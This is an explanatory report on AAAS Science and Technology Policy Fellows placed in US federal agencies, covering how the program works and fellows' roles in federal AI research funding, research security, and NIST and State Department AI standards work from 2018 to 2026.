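# AAAS policy fellows in federal agencies and their work on AI policy and standards

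## How AAAS places scientists in federal agencies

The Science and Technology Policy Fellowships bring scientists and engineers into the US federal government for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a membership society that covers all the sciences and publishes the journal *Science*, runs the program. Policy fellows work full time in a government office, mostly on policy or managing programs, and do little or no research. The similar title "elected AAAS Fellow" is an honor for scientific achievement and doesn't require government experience. Since about 2018, some policy fellows have worked on artificial intelligence, including research funding, diplomacy and technical standards (agreed documents on how to build, test or describe something).

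### From Congress to the agencies

The program began in 1973 with seven fellows, all in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Agencies had joined by 1981, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a cooperative agreement with AAAS to sponsor fellows. EPA (2024) reported that it had hosted 513 since then. USAID, the foreign aid agency that the government has since closed, joined in 1982, according to its *American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) Diplomacy Fellows Program*. The big research funders joined much later. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for a large share of basic research at US universities, says it has hosted more than 395 fellows since 2000. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency, joined in 2001.

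By the 2020s, most fellows worked in the executive branch. In 2023-24 the program had 276 fellows, 237 of them in 19 agencies or departments. The 2024-25 class, the last before agency placements fell, had 281.

These counts include fellows in their second year, so adding up successive classes counts many people twice. Rashada Alexander, the program's director, said in a July 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, that 150 to 200 people start each year and that a class comes to about 300. Between a third and a half of a class would then be second-year fellows. NSF's published roster for 2024-25 fits this, with 35 fellows who started in 2024 and 20 who started in 2023.

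### From application to renewal

Applicants need US citizenship and a doctorate in the social sciences, natural sciences, medicine or engineering. Engineers can also apply with a master's degree and three years of professional experience. Federal employees cannot apply. Applications are due November 1 for fellowships that start the following September, according to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*, which lists artificial intelligence among the topics a fellow might work on.

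AAAS runs the first round of selection. According to NIH's *Statement of Work*, which sets out what AAAS does for that agency, panels of former fellows review the applications, then selection committees interview semi-finalists by video and choose the finalists. AAAS decides who sits on the committees, but NIH has at least one member on each committee in the two subject areas where it recruits most regularly for health and data work. *American with a science PhD*, an older guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, adds that applicants write a policy memo and present it in the video interview.

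Finalists do not yet have a placement, so in the spring they spend about a week interviewing with offices that want a fellow. One fellow who interviewed in 2024 wrote on AAAS's blog about starting the week with only two interviews and having to ask other offices for more. After the interviews, finalists and offices each give AAAS a ranked list, and AAAS makes the matches. Alexander calls the principle behind this "free agency", meaning that nobody tells fellows what they will work on, whatever the source of the money. In practice, finalists can rank offices and refuse an offer, but 80,000 Hours warned its readers that finalists do not have complete control over where they are placed.

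The host office then arranges funding, a desk and the background check or security clearance, according to AAAS's *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026). At USAID, every fellow in 2020-21 needed either an investigation for a Secret clearance or a check for access to the agency's facilities. Clearances can be slow. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* says some fellows were still waiting for clearance as the contract neared its end in January 2022, though all had it by the handover to the next contractor.

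The fellowship year runs from September 1 to August 31 and begins with about two weeks of orientation on how the branches of government work. Within 45 days, the fellow and a mentor in the host office write a Fellowship Impact Plan, which lists the fellow's projects and learning activities. AAAS asks mentors to direct the fellow's work and, ideally, to meet with the fellow for at least half an hour every other week. An AAAS program manager checks on the placement once a year. At USAID, these visits lasted about an hour, and the manager spoke with the mentor alone, then with both together, then with the fellow alone, so that each could raise complaints freely.

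After six months, a fellow may go on a "detail", a loan to another office or agency. AAAS's *Executive Branch Fellows Details or Rotations* describes details as neither customary nor expected, and four parties may have to approve one. Because of these loans, a fellow may have done a given piece of work outside the agency listed beside their name. Many fellows renew at the end of the year, and the State Department allows up to 12 more months in most assignments.

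### Who pays, and who employs the fellow

The host agency normally pays for an agency fellow, but the fellow's legal status differs from one agency to another.

NIH hires fellows as temporary federal employees under Schedule A, a category of jobs that agencies may fill without the usual competitive examination. The agency pays their salaries through the federal payroll and pays AAAS a separate management fee for each fellow. Schedule A is for positions "not of a confidential or policy-determining character". One paragraph of the schedule, in eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service* (2026), covers fellowships with a limited pool of applicants and criteria set by the agency or an outside organization. Appointments under that paragraph may last no more than four years and give no claim to a permanent post. The Truman Foundation, a federal scholarship body, explains in *Hiring Authority* that an agency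 cannot convert the fellow to another federal appointment without competition when the time is up.

USAID used a different arrangement. Between 2018 and January 2022, the agency funded the program and supervised the fellows day to day, the contractor All Native Managed Services employed them, and AAAS ran the program as that contractor's subcontractor. USAID counted 133 fellows in that period. AAAS Fellowship Programs, Inc., a body tied to AAAS, took over in February 2022, and AAAS's help page *Systems Cheat Sheet AFPI Quick Links* shows that it has fellows on its staff. Fellows with the same title and similar work may therefore have different employers.

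Agencies don't always fund their fellows. Scientific societies have paid for some at the State Department. In one case from 2007-08, the American Institute of Physics says it funded a physicist's first year and the department funded the second.

### Rules on conflicts of interest and public statements

Fellows must follow the ethics rules of both AAAS and the host agency. According to a summary by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), federal ethics rules cover matters such as financial conflicts, outside work, gifts and jobs after leaving government. These rules apply chiefly to federal employees, so AAAS's own agreement matters more for fellows on a contractor's payroll.

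Applicants sign that agreement in *Step 7*, the last part of the application form. They promise to give no special consideration to any outside body that supports them, including AAAS. Someone who comes straight from a company must resign rather than take a leave of absence. Fellows may have to stop work on federally funded grants and give up seats on the boards of organizations that lobby the government. They must disclose possible conflicts of interest, though disclosure does not rule out an applicant. The host agency's ethics office must clear speaking fees and outside research.

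Fellows also need permission to publish on their fellowship work. Before an interview, they must check with the host office's press staff, and they must make clear that they speak for themselves and not for AAAS. AAAS's *Communication Policies, Platforms, Etc* advises anyone who has drafted legislation to credit the bill to the legislator and to say "I helped write this bill" rather than "I wrote this bill". These conventions probably partly explain why fellows' names so seldom appear on the documents they worked on.

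### How many fellows stay in government

The usual estimate is that 40 to 50 percent of fellows stay in government after the fellowship, but the evidence for it is weak. Alexander gave that range in the 2024 interview, counting government jobs at any level, including local and regional, but gave no sample, survey date or method. An older AAAS FAQ, quoted by 80,000 Hours, uses the same range for fellows who "continue working in the policy realm" in the year after the fellowship, "not necessarily in federal government". It says another 20 to 25 percent returned to their previous sector and 20 to 25 percent used the fellowship to move into something new. The FAQ's range would include think tank jobs, which Alexander's excludes. If both figures come from the same source, fewer than 40 to 50 percent of fellows stay in government, and fewer still in federal agencies.

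Some fellows stay in government after their fellowships. Alexander came to NIH as a fellow and worked there for about ten years. NIH has counted more than 30 former fellows in its senior positions. Elizabeth Tapanes, a conservation biologist, told EPA in 2024 of plans to stay as a permanent employee in the branch that hosted the fellowship. These examples don't show how the fellowship affected fellows' choices, since people who apply for a year in government already lean toward a government career.

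A fairer test would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed out. *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), from the People Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School, used that design and followed both groups into government jobs, other jobs and graduate school. Its results do not carry over to AAAS, whose fellows have mostly finished their doctorates before they start, but AAAS could run the same comparison on its own finalists. The evaluation at USAID was narrower. Mentors rated how well a fellow fitted into the office and whether the fellow's scientific input was evident in the office's work, and most of the feedback was positive. Those ratings measure satisfaction, and they come from people who had chosen the fellow.

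### The objection about outside influence

AAAS, a private society, chooses the candidates from whom agencies pick their fellows, and those fellows may then help draft federal policy without having gone through ordinary federal hiring. AAAS also has its own interests, since it takes public positions on scientific issues, from climate change to fetal tissue research, and its members depend on federal research money. Other groups can try to influence who applies. 80,000 Hours urged people trained in machine learning to apply, arguing that government decisions about AI could affect humanity's long-term future, and offered them advice and introductions.

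AAAS can propose a candidate, but it can place that person only in an office that has interviewed and ranked them. After placement, an agency official assigns the work. Where Schedule A applies, the job cannot involve determining policy. The ethics agreement also forbids favors to sponsors.

The answer is weaker on informal influence. A fellow who drafts the options a senior official chooses from has some say in the result, whatever the job's legal category. Conflict-of-interest rules also do little about a shared outlook, because nobody has to disclose an opinion. Still, the same is true of permanent staff, and 80,000 Hours recruited openly for the fellowship, while AAAS and the agencies choose the finalists. The objection would need evidence that a fellow had moved a decision in a sponsor's favor, or that one group's candidates had crowded out others.

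The objection is more pressing in Congress because of how the fellowships are funded. AAAS had to raise money to place a first group of six AI fellows in congressional offices in fall 2023, whereas the host agency normally pays for an agency fellow.

### Who does what in federal AI policy

No single agency is in charge of AI. The President sets the direction, often by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that a later President can revoke. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President and coordinates the agencies' research. This includes the National AI Initiative, a federal program of AI research, coordination and standards work under a law that took effect in January 2021.

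NSF funds AI research, mainly at universities. Ten of the 55 fellows on its 2024-25 roster were in its computing directorate, including four in the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds much of the agency's AI research. The roster lists their offices but not their projects, so it does not show how many worked on AI.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and standards but does not regulate AI companies. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI systems. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and tests advanced models.

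The Energy Department owns national laboratories with some of the world's fastest supercomputers and uses AI in science and nuclear security. The Defense Department develops and buys AI for military use and sets its own rules for it, including on autonomous weapons. The State Department represents the United States in international negotiations over AI, for instance at the United Nations. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* (2026) lists NIST, NSF and these three departments among the host agencies for 2026-27. It does not list OSTP, although a fellow at another agency could in principle go there on a detail.

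## AI research funding and research security, 2018 to 2022

The federal AI program took shape through an executive order in February 2019 and a law that took effect in January 2021. NSF hosted policy fellows throughout this period and, according to its roster, 20 of those who started between 2018 and 2022 were placed in its computing directorate. There are few public accounts of what they did there.

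### The 2019 executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), on February 11, 2019, starting what the White House called the American AI Initiative. The order provided no funding, but it required the heads of agencies that do or fund research to treat AI as a priority, as far as their missions allowed, when they drew up budgets for fiscal year 2020 and later. Each year, an agency had 90 days after Congress passed its budget to list the programs that the priority covered and estimate its AI spending on each. The estimates went to OSTP and to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget.

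NSF, NASA and four departments, including Energy and Defense, also had to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers where they could. NIST had 180 days to produce a plan for how the government would help write technical standards for AI. Agencies that gave educational grants had to consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship programs. The order's examples were mostly programs for students, young faculty and military recruits, and did not include policy fellowships like AAAS's.

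The order defined AI by what the government spends on it, including core techniques, prototypes and applications, along with the computing systems, data sets and standards that support them. This definition was so broad that agencies could count much of their general computing work as AI. It also makes it harder to tell which fellows worked on AI, since someone who helped fund supercomputers might qualify without ever handling a proposal on machine learning.

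### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress put the program into law, which a President cannot revoke as he can an executive order, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021. Under the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the initiative runs for ten years from January 1, 2021. Congress also chose a tighter definition of AI: a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

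The Act created a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP to serve as the government's point of contact on AI and support the committees that coordinate agencies' work. The office could borrow staff from other agencies. An interagency committee had to write a strategic plan for AI research within two years and propose a coordinated budget every year. OSTP's director co-chairs the committee with an official from Commerce, NSF or Energy, in rotation.

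A separate task force had to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power and data. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations, and its staff were also to be on loan from agencies.

Most of the research money was to go through existing agencies. Congress told NSF to set up a program of National AI Research Institutes, in which universities and their partners work on one sector, such as agriculture or health, or on a general problem such as trustworthiness. Awards last five years and are renewable. The institutes have continued through two changes of administration. In 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and a hub to coordinate them.

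A separate part of the United States Code required NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI and for finding bias in training data, take part in the bodies that write AI standards, and develop within two years a voluntary risk management framework, which became the AI RMF. Congress authorized $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but the money itself has to come from separate appropriations by Congress.

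### Fellows in NSF's computing directorate

The table shows the number of fellows on the NSF roster by the year they started. It includes the 2017 class, the last to start before the period, for comparison. The last column covers Information and Intelligent Systems, the division that funds AI.

| Starting year | All NSF fellows | Computing directorate | Information and Intelligent Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
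| 2017 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| 2018 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

There is no sign in the fellowship numbers that the executive order led NSF to look for more fellows in computing. The directorate took nine in 2017 and two in 2020, the second class to start after the order. It took six in 2022, one more than in 2018 but still fewer than in 2017. These numbers are small, and the 2021 figure may be too low. The roster lists all 17 fellows in the 2021 class as spending a single year at NSF, while most fellows in the classes around it stayed for two. NSF either never updated those entries or left out the people who renewed.

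Of the 20 computing fellows from 2018 to 2022, seven were in the Division of Computer and Network Systems, six were in the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, and three were in the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds shared computing and data systems. Three of the 20 split their time with another part of NSF. Even the fellows in Information and Intelligent Systems may not have worked on AI, because the division also funds research on databases and on how people use computers.

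Joseph Keller's work is the best documented of the group, though only one sentence describes it. Keller, who has a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT, was in Information and Intelligent Systems from 2018 to 2020. According to a biography from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI, Keller supported basic research funding in computational neuroscience and advanced computing. Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to study the brain and has long exchanged ideas with AI, so this work was close to AI research funding. The biography does not mention particular grants or programs.

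After NSF, Keller moved to the American Psychological Association, the first job in which Keller's portfolio explicitly included AI. The work covered federal agencies and legislation on AI and the future of work. Keller then joined the Brookings Institution, a think tank, on an Open Philanthropy fellowship. That fellowship also placed people in federal agencies, but it is separate from AAAS's program.

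The other five fellows in the division were Goli Yamini, who started in 2019; Stephanie Gage and Lisa Ulmer, who started in 2021; and Cristina Negoita and Neeti Pokhriyal, who started in 2022. The roster lists their office and dates, but no public account has been found of any AI work they did at NSF.

No policy fellow at OSTP or the National AI Initiative Office in these years has been identified by name. Such a placement would have been possible, since NSF's roster includes three fellows from the same classes at the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which does a similar job for nanotechnology. But the AI office was not created until 2021, and the roster would not necessarily show a fellow who went there on a detail.

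### A funding division and a policy office

NSF describes its placements as hands-on work in planning, developing and overseeing its programs. That could include work on a competition for AI institutes, in which NSF publishes a call for proposals and teams of universities apply. Program officers, the staff who run NSF's grant programs, recruit outside experts with no stake in the result to review the proposals. The program officers then recommend which to fund, and more senior officials approve the awards.

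A fellow might help find reviewers or summarize their comments. The Act bars agencies from needlessly duplicating an existing institute's work, so a fellow might also compare the proposed topics with those already funded. After the awards, the fellow might study which kinds of universities applied and which won. This example is hypothetical, but a document on Policy Commons, an online library of policy documents, describes a similar fellow's post in NSF's social science division. That fellow was to help analyze how NSF reviews proposals and how its grants and participants were distributed. The post may have belonged to a different fellowship program.

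Work like this can affect which researchers get money, but only within rules others have written. Tess deBlanc-Knowles's career is an example of policy writing in the same years. AFCEA (2024), a professional association for defense communications and technology, says deBlanc-Knowles spent two years as senior policy adviser in the National AI Initiative Office and co-chaired the task force on the National AI Research Resource during that assignment. The Policy Commons document adds that deBlanc-Knowles oversaw the 2023 update of the national strategic plan for AI research. Such a plan has a broader scope than a grant competition because it sets priorities for every agency in the Initiative rather than choosing among proposals in one program. Neither account describes deBlanc-Knowles as an AAAS fellow.

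Courtney Gibbons did both kinds of work as a fellow, slightly later. According to NSF, Gibbons spent a year as a congressional fellow with the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, working on policy subjects from data governance to AI, and then moved to the agency's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems in 2023.

### Why research security became an issue for AI

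Trump's 2019 executive order set two goals that were in tension. He wanted agencies to work with universities and foreign partners on AI, but also to keep "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" from acquiring American AI technology. The order called for an action plan within 120 days for protecting that technology and allowed the government to classify the plan.

In January 2021, during his last week in office, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which covers federally funded research in every field. The memorandum accuses some foreign governments, including China's, of using open research to avoid the cost and risk of doing their own and so to strengthen their economies and militaries. One concern was foreign governments' talent recruitment programs for scientists. Some let researchers keep an American job and federal grants while a foreign institution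 pays them, and some tell participants to hide the arrangement.

Disclosure rules can let an agency find out that a researcher has a second employer, or owes unpublished data to a foreign sponsor, before it awards the next grant. Their protection is limited in fields like AI, where researchers publish many of their methods and foreign governments can read them.

### What researchers must disclose

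NSPM-33 gave funding agencies a year to require four kinds of information from anyone leading a federally funded project:

- jobs and affiliations with other organizations
- other support for their research, including support that isn't money, such as laboratory space or visiting students whom someone else pays
- participation in programs sponsored by foreign governments, including applications still pending
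- academic and professional appointments, even unpaid or honorary ones

A professor applying for an AI grant would have to disclose an unpaid title at a university abroad and any visiting students on that university's payroll. If the same professor only reviewed proposals for NSF, the minimum rules would cover the title but not the students, because reviewers don't have to list other support. Program officers have to make all four disclosures, so a policy fellow with a program officer's duties presumably would too. Penalties for hiding something range from losing a grant to criminal prosecution.

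The defense law that contained the National AI Initiative Act also required applicants for federal research money to disclose their current and pending support, as the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* explains. Researchers therefore faced overlapping requirements from Congress, the White House and each agency, and many were unsure what to report. FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, reported that the Justice Department had prosecuted more than a dozen academic scientists for allegedly concealing ties to institutions in China. A jury convicted one of them, the chemist Charles Lieber, two weeks before the Biden administration published its guidance on the memorandum.

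That guidance, the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022), was meant to make the rules clear and uniform. The council is the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. Its guidance covers disclosure, permanent digital identifiers for researchers, penalties, information sharing between agencies, and security programs at research institutions. Eric Lander, OSTP's director, warned in the foreword that rules which drove away foreign talent or fueled xenophobia against Asian Americans could do more damage than any competitor. He also acknowledged a large gap in the guidance, which did not address how agencies would use the information researchers disclosed when deciding whom to fund.

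Lander gave agencies 120 days to develop model forms. NSF did not release the common forms until November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they took effect in May 2024.

The disclosure rules treat AI like any other field. *Federal Research Security Policies* (Blevins, 2025), another Congressional Research Service report, lists closer scrutiny of particular fields, such as quantum research, among Congress's options. The White House has since moved in that direction with a new national strategy that tightens restrictions on transferring know-how to China in AI and several other fields (FYI, *The Week of Aug 24, 2026*, 2026).

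### Who worked on research security

No policy fellow's name has turned up in connection with NSPM-33 or its guidance at NSF, OSTP, Energy or Defense. The National Science and Technology Council named the six people who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the guidance and one other contributor, from OSTP, but identified none of them as an AAAS fellow. It listed the 22 member agencies and offices without naming their staff, so a fellow could have drafted part of an agency's comments without any public record of it.

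Sara Barber, a physicist, came to Washington on an AAAS fellowship in 2015 and later spent seven years on the staff of the House Science Committee. According to the National Academies, Barber led the Democratic staff's work on research security there and helped advance provisions in the defense laws for 2020 and 2021 and in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Barber did this work as a congressional staff member, so it does not count as work by a fellow in an agency.

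Barber later became an adviser in NSF's research security office. In a presentation given in that role, *Research Security in Focus*, Barber (2025) listed the rules on security training and on research institutions' security programs as still in progress, more than three years after the guidance came out.

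## Fellows at State and NIST, 2022 to January 2025

From 2022, NIST and other agencies focused more on the risks of AI systems. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing those risks, and in October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave the agencies many new tasks. Jesse Dunietz, a former policy fellow who was by then a NIST employee, co-wrote three of the documents that followed.

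### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress had asked for the framework to help organizations manage AI's risks and build trustworthy systems. Guidance for ordinary software already existed, but NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives reasons AI needs its own. The data an AI system learns from may later change, which can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to understand, and its failures can be hard to detect.

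NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern:** set the organization's rules for AI and decide who is responsible for what
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong
- **Measure:** test the system for those risks and keep track of them
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them

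Govern applies to everything the organization does with AI, while the other three can apply to a single system.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency. Under Govern, the hospital names a doctor who can switch the system off and decides what share of urgent messages the system may miss. Under Map, the staff list the people affected and find that the vendor tested the system only on English messages, though many patients write in Spanish. Under Measure, they run the system on last year's messages, compare its rankings with the nurses' separately for each language, and find that it misses far more urgent messages in Spanish. Under Manage, the hospital uses the system only for English messages, has nurses read every Spanish message, and repeats the test every few months.

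The framework sets no limit on how many missed messages are acceptable. NIST calls this decision risk tolerance and leaves it to each organization and any laws that apply. Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework carefully and make opposite decisions about the same product. NIST also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks. An organization can show that it followed a sensible process, but this is weaker evidence of safety than passing an agreed test.

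### Who wrote the framework

Elham Tabassi, a career NIST official, led the work. Tabassi joined NIST as a bench scientist in 1999 and later became the first federal AI standards coordinator, according to *Elham Tabassi*, a biography from Brookings, the think tank Tabassi joined after NIST. NIST cites the framework as Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, with no other author.

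Many people outside NIST contributed. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to Congress in fall 2023, Tabassi said that companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits had all given input.

The framework credits no policy fellow and has no acknowledgments section. The speaker biographies NIST published for the second and third workshops include no serving policy fellow. Several speakers were other kinds of fellows, including Alondra Nelson, then the acting head of OSTP, who is an elected AAAS Fellow, and Kathy Baxter of Salesforce, who was a visiting AI fellow at NIST.

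The closest case is Tony Barrett, a risk analyst who had once been a fellow at the Department of Homeland Security under AAAS and ASME, the mechanical engineers' society. At the third workshop Barrett, by then a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke as an outside expert on "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular sector or use.

### Jesse Dunietz at the State Department

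Dunietz is the best-documented fellow. He has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and had researched how computers process language, including at Google and a small startup. As a policy fellow, he led the State Department's international work on AI and human rights, according to OECD's *Jesse Dunietz*, a speaker biography for a 2024 event.

That is a lot of responsibility for a fellow, though speakers often supply their own biographies. The fellow's work was only one part of the department's AI diplomacy. Johns Hopkins University's *Lessons in AI Diplomacy* (2026) credits Daniel Remler, State's former AI coordinator, with leading the negotiations on many of the main international documents, including the G7 code of conduct on AI and the joint statements from AI summits.

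Few public details exist about Dunietz's day-to-day work. Georgetown University's *AI meets human rights meets diplomacy*, the notice for a talk he gave about his first nine months at State, advertises anecdotes about being a computer scientist in government and lessons on where technical expertise does and doesn't matter, but mentions no particular negotiation or document.

None of these accounts gives the dates of the fellowship. Dunietz had joined NIST by July 26, 2024, the date of the earliest reports under his name in NIST's *Search Publications by*, which marks him as a federal employee. Fellowship years end on August 31, so if he finished his last year, he left State by the end of August 2023, before Biden signed the executive order. He probably did, but he could have left partway through the following year.

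The State Department worked with NIST and USAID on a *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which is close to Dunietz's subject. The profile shows how to use the AI RMF together with international human rights law, and NIST (2025) describes it as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society. NIST's descriptions do not name the profile's authors, so there is no basis for crediting it to Dunietz.

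### The October 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on October 30, 2023. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. It also set deadlines for agencies that ran for a year or more, and the law firm Covington & Burling tracked their progress each month.

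The table lists some of the main tasks for the four agencies. NIST did much of the work assigned to its parent, the Commerce Department.

| Agency | Task | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, and guidelines for testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 270 |
| Commerce (NIST) | Report on ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated content | 240 |
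| Commerce (NIST), with State | Plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad | 270 |
| State, with USAID | Publish a guide to AI in developing countries and an international research agenda | 365 |
| Energy | Plan tools for testing whether AI models could help create nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats | 270 |
| Defense | Run a pilot project using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software | 180 |
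| Defense | Commission a National Academies study of how AI affects biological risks | 120 |

NIST had already started work on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. In June 2023 it launched a public working group on the subject, which Tabassi told Congress had attracted about 1,000 participants. NIST published the resulting companion to the AI RMF in July 2024, with Dunietz as one of eight authors. He had a larger part in two other reports, listed first of four authors on one and second of six on the other.

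### The plan for AI standards abroad

NIST published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) in response to the order's request for a standards plan. Private bodies write most technical standards in the United States, with the government as one participant among many, while in some other countries the government takes the lead. If countries adopt different standards, a company may have to test and document the same AI product several times, so the plan favors shared international standards.

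NIST sorted possible subjects for standards by how urgent they were and how much science there was to build on:

- **Ready for work on standards:** terminology, some testing methods, records of where digital content came from, risk management, and security and privacy, among others
- **In need of more research first:** the energy use of AI models, shared test data, and ways to check that a product meets a standard
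- **In need of much more basic research:** explanations of why a system produced a given output, and how people and AI systems can best work together

Even subjects that were ready for standards included areas that were not. In testing, for instance, NIST thought there was enough research for standards on measuring bias, but not yet for some kinds of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It warned that a standard written ahead of the science could be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. But governments may write their own rules while they wait, and NIST acknowledged that international standards take a long time to agree on. It later tried to speed up the process with its "zero drafts" project.

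The plan recommends more research, more government participation in standards bodies, training for newcomers, and diplomacy to bring countries' approaches closer together. It also suggests which agencies should lead each action. Under the plan, State would help translate key documents, discuss standards with other governments, and use foreign aid to help people from partner countries take part. Six agencies, including Energy and Defense, would steer their research toward the priority subjects. These were suggestions, and the plan itself provided no money for them.

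NIST received more than 65 comments on AI standards before writing the draft and another 57 after releasing it in April 2024. NIST's list of commenters on the draft includes trade groups such as BSA, which represents software companies, as well as Control AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, also sent comments. NIST says it revised the draft in response to the comments and a discussion with members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium.

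The plan has a passage on human rights commitments in standards work, which was close to Dunietz's subject at State. His fellowship may well have prepared him for the job, but the passage could have been there without him. His co-authors were Tabassi, Kamie Roberts and Mark Latonero, and Latonero had founded a program on data and human rights at a research institute. NIST does not say who wrote which part.

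Dunietz later discussed the shortage of standards with current fellows. Notes from the AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group's *Career Chat with Jesse Dunietz (NIST)* (2025) record the view that the European Union's AI Act was strong in concept but would be very hard to implement without standards for risk management. It is unclear from the notes how much of this was Dunietz's own opinion.

### The synthetic content report

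Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI or another algorithm has generated or substantially altered. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, published on November 20, 2024, reviews technical ways to identify such content and limit its harms, from fraud with cloned voices to sexual images of children. NIST cites the report as Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, announced the report as its first guidance on synthetic content.

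The report covers two main approaches. The first is to record where content came from. A watermark hides a signal in the content itself, for example in the pixels of an image, while metadata is information attached to the file, such as which tool made it and when. Websites may strip metadata when someone uploads an image, but a well-made watermark is likely to survive. Signed metadata can carry more detail and lets the recipient check its source, so NIST suggests that combining the two may be useful.

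The second approach is detection, in which software looks for a watermark, metadata, or other signs that AI produced the content. NIST thought that looking for these other signs might suit analysts, such as those at social media companies, better than the general public.

NIST did not recommend any single technique. For uses where mistakes have serious consequences, such as election security or criminal investigations, it advised several layers of protection. To prevent sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, it discussed filtering training data, user requests and model output, and keeping digital fingerprints of known images. It also called for more testing and for international standards, so that one company's tools could read another's labels.

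NIST acknowledged that researchers had not fully tested many of the techniques and that most might be years away from wide use on phones. A label can also mislead. A genuine photograph of a riot posted with the wrong date and city would still pass every technical check, and viewers might trust it more as a result.

NIST had released a draft for public comment in April 2024, and especially wanted views on its completeness and clarity. Two privacy groups, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) and the World Privacy Forum (2024), were among those who commented. The subject bears on privacy because a record of where a file came from can also reveal who made it.

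### Fellows at Energy and other agencies

The order's tasks for Energy and Defense suited people with scientific training, and both departments host policy fellows. David Coffey, a fellow at Energy, helped lead the AI policy group that hosted Dunietz's talk. The AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group's *Leadership Team* also lists Claire Lunde at NSF, Michael Mykins at NIH and Nathaniel Robinson at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

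The group brings together current and former fellows interested in AI so they can share what they know across agencies. Its list is undated and does not describe the four fellows' work in their own offices, so it shows that they were interested in AI policy but not that any of them worked on the executive order.

### The order's revocation

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under it and to change or withdraw anything that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

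The AI RMF had a firmer legal basis than the standards plan, because Congress had called for it by law, while the plan depended on the revoked order. NIST was due to report to the President on the plan's priority actions within 180 days of publishing it, or by about January 22, two days after the revocation. NIST kept the plan and in April 2025 issued a new version, credited to Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025), with only minor editorial changes.

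## Fewer placements and new priorities, 2025 to 2026

Federal agencies had fewer than half as many policy fellows in 2025-26 as two years earlier. Meanwhile, the Trump administration gave those agencies new AI priorities, with more emphasis on adoption, security and competition with China. The only current or former fellow found named in work on these priorities is Jesse Dunietz, a former fellow who by 2026 led a standards group at NIST.

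### The fall in placements

AAAS gave the size of the 2025-26 class in a template that universities could use to announce their scientists' fellowships.

| Placement | 2023-24 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | 237 | 102 | down 57% |
| Congress | 38 | 38 | none |
| Outside government (new pilot) | 0 | 6 | new |
| Other | 1 | 2 | up by one |
| Total | 276 | 148 | down 46% |

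The executive branch's share of the class fell from 86 to 69 percent, and the share in Congress rose from 14 to 26 percent.

These figures are approximate. AAAS warns that class size changes in the first few months, partly because some fellows wait longer than others for security clearances. It is also unclear from the template whether the 148 include second-year fellows, as the earlier totals did. If they do not, the actual drop was smaller.

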